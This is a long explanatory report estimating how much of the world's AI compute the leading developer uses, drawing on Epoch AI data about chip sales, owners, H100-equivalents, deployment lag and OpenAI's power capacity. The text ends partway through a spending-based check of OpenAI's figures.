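# Estimates of the Leading AI Developer's Share of World AI Compute

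## What a share of world AI compute measures

Developers train and run AI models on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which they own or rent in large data centres. AI compute is the combined capacity of those chips at a given date, and a developer's share is the part it owns or uses. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), put the share of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at around 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI was probably the largest user then, though Google DeepMind was close and may have been ahead.

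All such figures are estimates, because chipmakers mostly do not disclose how many chips they sell and developers rarely disclose which chips they have. *AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore uses indirect evidence, such as the electrical capacity of data centres and reported spending on compute.

The figure attracts interest partly because some forecasts have one company pulling ahead of the rest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems overtake humans at every task during 2027. Its central company is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer with the largest data centres ever built and a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The scenario relies on its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which assumes that the leading company's share of world AI compute rises from about 5% at the end of 2024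 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. Outsiders can compare that path with real companies over time if they know what total the share is measured against.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is in practice a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a computer combines with an input by multiplying and adding. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a computer can do huge numbers of them at once. An AI chip is a processor designed to do this. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and most of the rest comes from Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, mainly Trainium. Ordinary processors can do the same operations, but much less efficiently, and estimates of AI compute leave them out. Dean excludes chips with less than roughly a quarter of the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use in 2023 and 2024.

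Developers use the chips for training, research and inference. Training sets the model's parameters. The model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, then learns through further practice to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Research here means experiments, many of them small training runs, that staff use to find out which methods are worth using at full scale. Inference is running a finished model for its users, such as when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

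According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. A developer can move capacity among inference, research and training as its priorities change, which is a good reason to count all three when measuring its compute.

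### Counting in H100-equivalents

A simple count of chips would be misleading because their speeds differ so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Nvidia's newer GB200 chip at about two and a half times the speed of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about two thirds the speed. Estimates therefore usually convert all chips into H100-equivalents (H100e).

One H100e is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. This low-precision format suits much AI work. A fleet's total in H100e is the sum of its chips' peak 8-bit speeds divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode.

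Some arithmetic gives a feel for the size of the unit. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Dean assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the peak. So a single H100 would need

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or nearly 1,600 years. A million H100s would need about 14 hours if the work divided among them perfectly, which it would not. In practice a developer would spread such a fleet over many jobs, and Epoch AI reckons that 1 million H100e could support dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

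H100e measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed, as given on its specification sheet. It does not account for differences in how much memory chips have, how quickly they can move data in and out of it, or how well their software works. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference depends more on moving data, and Dean uses memory bandwidth instead of H100e to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run. Two developers with equal H100e could therefore differ noticeably in how many users they can serve. For comparing whole fleets that do a mixture of work, nobody has proposed a clearly better unit that can be calculated from public data.

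### What compute limits

A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas before committing to one, and run more copies of the result. Trying more ideas may matter most. Dean expects that as AI systems take over research work, ideas and labour will become plentiful while the chips needed to test the ideas stay scarce. His forecast has experiments using 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 35% by late 2027. The number of copies also matters in this forecast because the copies do the research, so a company that can run twice as many has roughly twice the staff.

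All of this depends on the absolute amount of compute, but the share helps show where a developer stands against its competitors. A company with 2 million H100e is in a very different position if its competitors have 200,000 each than if they have 2 million each, and a forecast of a single dominant developer is a claim about relative compute. The share also shows how much room a developer has to grow. A developer that uses a small part of the world's chips can expand faster than the industry by taking capacity that would otherwise go to others. Epoch AI argues that once the top developers use most of the supply, their growth has to slow towards the rate at which the world makes chips, unless chip production speeds up.

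### Owners and users

Google's share of world AI compute is much larger when measured by the chips it owns than by the chips its AI developer, DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimated that Google held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total and more than any other company. DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, used perhaps a tenth of the world's working compute. The rest of Google's chips served cloud customers, who rent computing capacity by contract, or ran other products such as ad selection. Using the ownership figure as a measure of Gemini's compute therefore overstates it by a factor of two or more.

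The compute owner is the company that holds the chips, regardless of who uses them. The compute user is the developer that runs its research, training and inference on them. Most large owners are hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres. These are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which together own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

By contrast, counting chips by owner understates the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a smaller, AI-focused cloud company), and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so a ranking of owners almost entirely omits the developer that was probably the largest user.

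The most likely reason for all this renting is the cost of buying. Dean puts the total cost of owning one H100e at about $25,000 in 2025. At that price, the roughly 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of the year would have cost more than $40 billion, while its reported cloud bill for 2025 was about $16 billion. The hyperscalers could pay for chips with money from their established businesses, and cloud contracts let a young company spread the expense over years. This may change, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI was the exception among independent developers. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI owned most of the compute it used.

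A developer's share of compute use is the relevant figure for judging what it can train this year, while ownership matters for judging who decides where the chips go when a contract runs out. The location of a data centre doesn't establish either, since customers anywhere can use its machines through cloud services. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about national shares.

Even "user" can be ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and it is debatable whether those chips should count toward OpenAI's total. OpenAI has earned money from them but cannot switch them to research. Epoch AI excludes them from OpenAI's total but includes the comparable capacity in Anthropic's, which Anthropic pays for. It thinks this choice could change either company's total by 10 to 25%.

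### Out of what total, and on what date

The denominator can be either sold or operational compute. Sold compute is the capacity of all the AI chips sold up to a date, which was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit or in servers not yet connected. Operational compute is the part that is installed and available for work. Its size depends on the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first availability in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates about 16 million H100e with a three-month lag and about 12 million with a six-month lag.

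OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 9% of the sold total, 11% of the larger operational total and 15% of the smaller one. An operational total is the fairer comparison here because the estimate of OpenAI's compute starts from the power capacity of data centres it was already using. Similarly, a count of what Google has bought should be compared with the sold total.

The compute figures used to calculate a share should be from the same date, because AI compute is growing so fast. World AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, or 1.8 every six months. Dividing a developer's compute in December by the world total for the following June would therefore give little more than half its true share. OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.4 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, so a figure for "2025" with no month could fall almost anywhere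 in that range.

Compute can also move from one developer to another without changing the world total. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, which xAI had built for itself. The estimates for individual developers stop at December 2025, so they do not reflect this transfer.

### Most compute or best model

A frontier lab is a developer of the most capable AI models. Epoch AI believes five of them had more compute than any other developers in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI would in principle also count developers with fewer chips and competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, but has not yet covered them.

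"Leading" can mean having the most compute or having the best model, and one developer may not have both. DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 (central estimates are 1.6 million and 1.2 million H100e, though the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably). Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at agentic coding, in which the model carries out many programming steps by itself. Meta's laboratory had around a million H100e and was spending heavily to catch up. Compute gives a developer the chance to build a better model, but the developer may waste it, use it to serve users, or have worse ideas than a rival with less compute.

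Unless qualified, "leading developer" means the frontier lab that uses the most compute. It could also mean the lab with the best models. In the scenario, OpenBrain has both the biggest data centres and the best models, so it is the leader under either definition. For real companies, the choice of definition can change the leader's share considerably. On the central estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, so anyone who defined the leader by model quality and thought Anthropic had the better models would have given the leader a share about a third smaller.

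## Counting the world's AI chips and assigning them to owners

To work out any developer's share we need a world total, but nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. The total can be estimated from sales, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them report revenue every quarter. Another method is to add up the known data centres, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does something like this to compare countries. This method covers less than sales do, because outsiders don't know about every facility, and the large sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

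Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data set counts deliveries of Nvidia's chips since 2022, Google's since 2023 and the other designers' since 2024. A second data set, *AI Chip Owners*, divides the same chips among the companies that bought them.

### Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, so errors in its numbers matter most. Every quarter it reports the revenue of its data-centre business, split into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $102.3 billion two years later, and $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, based on what Nvidia's executives told investors about each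 quarter's sales. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price.

The simplest case is the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Analysts put its 2024 sales at a little over $12 billion, and it cost roughly $12,000, which gives

$12 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip = 1 million chips.

Prices for the main models are harder to establish because Nvidia negotiates privately with its large customers. Some customers also buy chips alone while others buy whole servers, and by one estimate a server with eight H100s sells for 38% more than the eight chips. Epoch AI assumes an average of $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and the closely related H200 in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the newer GB200. If the true price is 10% higher than assumed, the estimated number of chips is about 10% too high.

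Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's numbers instead would add nearly 0.9 million H100e, or less than 5% of the world total. The real gap may be smaller, because Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell models, which have less compute per chip, than Epoch AI assumes. I would treat Epoch AI's Nvidia count as accurate to within perhaps 10%.

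### Google's TPUs and AMD's chips

Through 2025 Google kept its TPUs and rented them out, so it had no sales revenue from them to report. But it buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them, arranges their manufacturing, and publishes its revenue. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that 65 to 70% of its AI revenue came from custom processors and the rest from networking, which implies $8 to $8.5 billion for processors. Meta, the other large customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion for 2025, partly by assuming that Google's spending on TPUs grew in line with its total capital spending.

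Neither company publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the parts: the processor itself, its memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board and power supply. It then adds Broadcom's profit. With a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for

$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

On this basis, Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, which costs around $5,000 to make. The news site The Information reported the same price, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

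The hardest step is estimating which TPU generations Google bought with the money. In January 2026, after experts commented on its first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that Google had moved to new generations faster. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined compute rose by 36%, because newer chips do far more arithmetic per dollar. The TPU estimate is now 3.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. A 36% rise accounts for about a million of that, almost all of it from a revised guess about the product mix.

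AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling AI chips on the open market, reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre division, which also sells ordinary processors. The company said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI has to guess their share of the division's revenue, which it puts at 25% to 53% depending on the quarter. It then estimates the number of chips sold by dividing their revenue by prices that range from about $10,000 for older models to $30,000 for the newest. AMD sells so much less than Nvidia that even a large error in this estimate would barely change the world total.

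### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Amazon disclosed a figure directly, telling investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". The word could mean delivered or installed, and the statement came five weeks after the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities add only about 10% uncertainty.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It started from two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that together held around a million, and guessed what fraction of all Trainium2 chips that was. The campus count was a sound minimum, but the guess about the number of chips elsewhere was much too high. Amazon also has between 200,000 and a million older chips, each about 30% as fast as a Trainium2. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3, which became generally available only in December 2025.

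Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to estimate its sales. Epoch AI's best estimates are about 450,000 chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, equivalent to 180,000 and 530,000 H100e. These estimates assume that Huawei sold every chip it produced. The analysts disagree, and the US Commerce Department gave a figure of only 200,000 chips for 2025, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China.

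Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI excludes the small chips meant for other devices and gets about 110,000 AI chips for 2025. They add less than 30,000 H100e at 0.26 H100e each, which is too little to affect anyone's share.

### Adding the chips together

The last step is to convert these counts to H100e. Epoch AI lists the Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations a second, against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so one of them counts as

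1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66 H100e,

and 1.4 million of them count as about 0.92 million H100e. The same calculation for every model gives the world total.

| Designer | Main evidence | Sold by the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Own revenue divided by estimated prices | over 13 million |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue divided by estimated prices | 3.7 million |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | Company disclosure | 0.9 million |
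| Huawei | Outside analysts | 0.7 million |

These add up to a little over 18 million. AMD's chips, Amazon's older ones and rounding explain the difference from 20 million.

In most of the sales data's 90% intervals for individual chips, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The total should be proportionally less uncertain, because errors for different designers partly cancel. In two large revisions in early 2026, for example, Epoch AI raised its TPU estimate by about a million H100e and cut its Trainium2 estimate by about 0.7 million, changing the world total by only a percent or two. An error in Nvidia's prices would not cancel in this way.

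Researchers can also approach the count through manufacturing data. Epoch AI has a separate data set on how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. It covers the processors, the high-bandwidth memory beside them and the packaging that joins the two. A designer can't ship more chips than these supplies allow, so a large seller missing from the sales data would probably show up as unexplained demand for memory, packaging or processor capacity.

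### From sold chips to working chips

A chip enters the sales data when its vendor records the revenue. Nvidia does this on delivery, but it often delivers to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may still be months away from use. Someone first has to build it into a server, ship the server, and install it in a data centre with enough power and cooling.

There is little hard evidence on how long chips take to install after delivery. The best comes from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, which said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue. By the end of the year, its management described installing over 50,000 Blackwell chips "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings. Whole product generations can also run late. Many GB200 systems sat idle for months in early 2025 after cloud companies received them, because their racks overheated. Epoch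 AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300 that followed. It assumes a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

With a lag of one quarter between sale and use, the chips in use at the end of December 2025 are those that vendors had sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, they are the chips sold by the end of June, or about 12 million. Each extra quarter of lag removes about 4 million H100e, roughly what the industry sold in each of the last two quarters of 2025. Sales have grown so fast that one quarter's sales make up a fifth of everything sold since 2022.

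Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's lag at the end of 2025 was around five weeks. Applying that lag to the whole world would give over 18 million H100e, but CoreWeave specialises in getting chips running quickly, and its figure leaves out the time that chips spend with server assemblers. However, a long lag is hard to sustain, because a company loses money on a $35,000 chip left in storage, and buyers who cannot install the chips they have will eventually order fewer. So 16 million seems a reasonable central figure, and 12 million looks rather low for a period when the worst GB200 problems were over.

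Using a single lag for all chips is a simplification that tends to make the operational total too low. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry where two thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start immediately. World AI compute tripled during 2025, so about 6.7 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2024. With a uniform lag of one year, only those 6.7 million would be running at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, a third of the 13.3 million sold during 2025 would also be running, bringing the total to around 11 million.

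### Assigning chips to buyers

Some chips are easy to assign. Google owned all the TPUs through 2025 and Amazon owns all the Trainium chips. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group, because American rules make it legally risky for foreign customers to buy them and better chips are available outside China.

Nvidia's chips are difficult to assign to owners because the company doesn't publish sales to named buyers. It does tell investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For most of 2025 their combined share was about 50%. This excludes Meta's purchases, because Meta did not sell cloud services.

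To divide that half among the companies, Epoch AI turns to analysts. Bloomberg's estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia had counted chips instead. Its figures for purchases of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 were 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. If these five made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft's part was

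485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45% = 18%,

which is close to Bloomberg's 19%. Data-centre products were about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of the data-centre business was about 21%.

These estimates stop around the beginning of 2025, and Nvidia's sales in 2025, measured in H100e, were almost three times those of 2024. Epoch AI therefore adjusts the shares to fit what Nvidia has said and what the buyers have spent. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which is implausible for a company spending heavily on AI. It left Microsoft at 21%, put Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and gave Oracle 7 to 8%.

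A share of revenue also needs a correction before it becomes a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. Suppose that hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*. Then each dollar buys them

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10%, the result is 1.03 to 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%. It also gives them none of the slower models that Nvidia made for China.

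Two other owners, CoreWeave and xAI, reveal enough to be counted directly. CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, then 850 megawatts a year later. Dividing the added capacity by the power needed for each chip then on sale gives about 247,000 more chips. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that a fleet of this size should earn $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip count from the capacity of the company's two Memphis data centres.

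There is less evidence about AMD's customers. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI uses these shares as high-end estimates for 2025, with a range of 30 to 60% for Meta.

### The owners at the end of 2025

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, far more than any other company. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

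Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together own 71% of the total, or about 14.2 million H100e. Subtracting Google's 5 million and Meta's 2.3 million leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which can be divided roughly using the purchase shares above. Microsoft has at least 3 million, counting its 21% of Nvidia's chips and its AMD chips. Amazon has about as many Nvidia chips as Google (1.2 million H100e), plus about a million H100e in chips of its own design. Oracle has around a million. In the table, the figures without intervals for these three companies come from this arithmetic, not from Epoch AI's model.

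| Owner | AI compute sold to it by the end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.3–5.9 |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 | |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Amazon | a little over 2 | |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.2 | |
| Oracle | about 1 | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |
| xAI | 0.55 | |
| Everyone else | about 3 | |

Meta and Amazon are too close to rank with any confidence. For other pairs, it can be fairly clear which company bought more even when their intervals overlap. Part of the uncertainty about each company comes from not knowing exactly how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and Epoch AI points out that an error in that total would move the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers up or down together.

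"Everyone else" holds about 16% of the total. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of it. Other owners include national laboratories, firms that prefer to run their own machines, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies own most of these projects, so this category overlaps with the smaller clouds.

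Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the four largest American owners. The newsletter issue *Weekly: Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes a New York Times report that gives the underlying estimate as 1.16 million H100e, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024. Chinese companies' compute nearly quintupled in under two years, but their share fell because the rest of the world bought compute even faster.

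Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 14%. The world total would stay the same, since Nvidia had already recorded the sales. Most of the chips would move from the "everyone else" category, because smugglers seem to have obtained them through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. The Chinese share would still exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

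### How the ownership estimates have changed

Epoch AI has published two different figures for the hyperscalers' combined share of the world's compute. On 14 April 2026 it wrote that the five companies controlled about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The next day it corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e. According to its changelog, the data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "other". The correction raises the hyperscalers' share from 68% (14.2 million of 21 million H100e) to 71% (14.2 million of 20 million). The corrected series rises from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's launch article for the ownership data is dated 6 April but gives the higher figure of "over 70%", so Epoch AI presumably updated it afterwards.

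The rise may not continue. The five hyperscalers made up slightly more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Nvidia said its other customers drove its growth that quarter.

Older rankings often put Microsoft first because they counted only Nvidia's chips. In Omdia's count for 2024, Microsoft bought nearly three times as many of these chips as Google, which came fourth. Such counts also measure one year's purchases, while estimating a share of world compute requires the accumulated stock. Omdia's absolute numbers may also have been too low. Meta had said that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, 50% more than Omdia's figure, and Epoch AI suspects that Omdia's data did not cover the full year. The counts are therefore better used only for the proportions between companies.

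An early version of Epoch AI's ownership estimates added TPUs, which put Google in front. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* described those estimates when Nvidia's sales since 2022 totaled only about 3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced the present sales data in January 2026. By then, the total for all designers had passed 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The later figure of 20 million reflects both further sales and the upward revision of the TPU figures.

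The latest ownership shares are for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI had not finalised its data for the first quarter of 2026 when it calculated the 71%. TPUs will certainly need new treatment in 2026, because the current rule assigns all of them to Google and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's statements as a target of one gigawatt of these TPUs in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. That would be 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire stock at the end of 2025.

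### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI's count excludes Meta's and Microsoft's own AI chips. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. The count also excludes Intel's Gaudi chips, those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and consumer graphics cards, which some people use for small AI jobs. Epoch AI thinks the missing data-centre chips make up less than 10% of the world's stock. Including them would lower Google's share from a quarter to about 23% at the lowest.

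Retired chips, by contrast, inflate the total, because Epoch AI never subtracts them. Chips may last three to six years, and some of those sold in 2022 have surely gone out of use. But this hardly matters, because compute has grown so fast. If it grew a little over threefold in each of the last two years, chips sold before 2024 make up about a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025, and removing them all would still leave 18 million H100e.

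### How the ranking depends on the unit

Some chips look much better or worse when measured by something other than peak arithmetic speed. Memory matters more than Epoch AI's choice of 8-bit arithmetic, which makes little difference because most chips run about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long.

A Trainium2 counts as only two thirds of an H100 but has a similar amount of memory. A Blackwell B200 has about twice the memory of a Trainium2 but counts as nearly four times as many H100e when installed in a GB200 system. If chips were counted by memory capacity, Amazon's own would count for about twice as much relative to Blackwell as they do now, and Amazon would probably move clearly ahead of Meta.

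Google's lead might shrink if chips were weighted by memory, because the TPUv6e, its main model of 2025, has much less memory than the TPUv5p, which it built for training. Google's TPUs would have to count for about half as much before Microsoft matched its total. That is conceivable with a memory measure, but Epoch AI notes that arithmetic speed is the better guide for training, and Google has a large lead in arithmetic speed.

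Counting chips in H100e may understate how many users Chinese companies could serve with Nvidia's H20. Each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so the million that Nvidia sold in 2024 add only 150,000 to China's total. Yet buyers paid about $12,000 for each, or $80,000 per H100e, when an H100 cost less than $30,000. Some of that premium reflects the lack of alternatives in China, but some probably reflects the chip's usefulness for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory. The export rules restricted memory far less than arithmetic speed.

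Measuring by electrical power would change the ranking less. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment supports about 1,000 H100e of TPUs, 950 of a typical recent mix of Nvidia chips, or 750 of Trainium2. At those rates, Google's fleet would need about 5 gigawatts when fully installed, and Amazon's and Meta's about 2.5 each, so Google would still rank first. The drawback of measuring by power is that a company with old chips can use as much electricity as a rival with new ones but get far less computing from it.

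## Estimating the compute of a laboratory that rents or runs its own data centres

Sales records are little help in estimating the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips from cloud companies. Outsiders can instead use the electricity that a laboratory's data centres draw, its spending on computing, or the chips at particular sites. The best method depends on what the company has disclosed. OpenAI has published its power capacity, and SpaceXAI runs most of its work at two sites that its parent has described in detail. Anthropic has published neither its power capacity nor a detailed description of its sites, so estimates of its compute rely partly on information from a competitor.

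All these estimates count the chips available to a laboratory, whether in use or idle. Epoch AI does not model how much of the time the chips run.

### OpenAI's power

OpenAI's finance chief reported that the company had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures. No other frontier lab has disclosed its capacity over time in this way.

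To estimate the number of chips from a data centre's power, we divide by the total power used per chip. This is well above the chip's own rating because the data centre also powers the servers' ordinary processors, memory and fans, the networking equipment that connects the servers, and cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips.

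IT power leaves out the cooling and building loads. A standard server with H100s draws 1,275 watts for each chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1,453 watts. One megawatt of IT power therefore supports

1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 = 688 H100s.

The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt can power about 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

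The conversion from power to compute depends heavily on how new the chips are. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched Nvidia's sales mix, allowing for a deployment lag and excluding the models made for China. It also assumes that old chips stay in the fleet, since large cloud contracts often run for about five years. These assumptions give OpenAI about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, plus some older A100s. The whole fleet then averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

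Epoch AI also raises the power figure slightly, from 1,900 to 1,950 megawatts, because it thinks OpenAI's internal total is a little more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate is then

1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e.

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million. It comes from repeating the calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs, then discarding the lowest and highest 5% of the answers.

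The same method gives 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 at the end of 2024. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years while its compute grew about 17-fold, because the chips it added did more arithmetic per watt. The additions in 2025 average more than 1,000 H100e per megawatt, which implies that about two thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips.

The estimate of 1.74 million H100e assumes that OpenAI added Hopper and Blackwell chips in the same proportion as the average Nvidia customer, which may not be true. Its total would have been about 1.3 million H100e if it had added only Hoppers in 2025, and just under 2 million if it had added only Blackwells. Cloud companies may well have given such an important customer their newest machines early, in which case 1.74 million is too low. But the first GB200 systems overheated, which may have made early access of little use for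 part of the year.

### IT power or facility power

Friar did not state whether her figures included cooling. If they did, the calculation overstates how much computing equipment OpenAI had. Epoch AI takes facility power to be between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power, so 1.9 GW of facility power would mean 1.1 to 1.7 GW of IT power and about 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e.

Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the IT reading agrees better with an estimate based on OpenAI's spending. But if the spending estimate helped Epoch AI decide how to read the power figure, its agreement with the power-based estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks.

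Rounding matters much less for 2025 than for earlier years. A figure given to the nearest 0.1 GW can be off by 0.05 GW, which is a quarter of OpenAI's capacity in 2023 but under 3% of its capacity in 2025. OpenAI's published chart doesn't give more precise figures, because Epoch AI found that the heights of the bars matched the rounded labels. The 17-fold growth is therefore less certain than the 2025 level.

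### Checking OpenAI's estimate against its spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total can't go straight into the calculation, because a company that is growing fast spends much more in December than in January. We need the annual rate at which it was spending at the end of the year. If spending grows smoothly by a factor *g* each year, the year-end rate is

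annual total × ln *g* ÷ (1 − 1/*g*).

OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4, so the rate at the end of 2025 was

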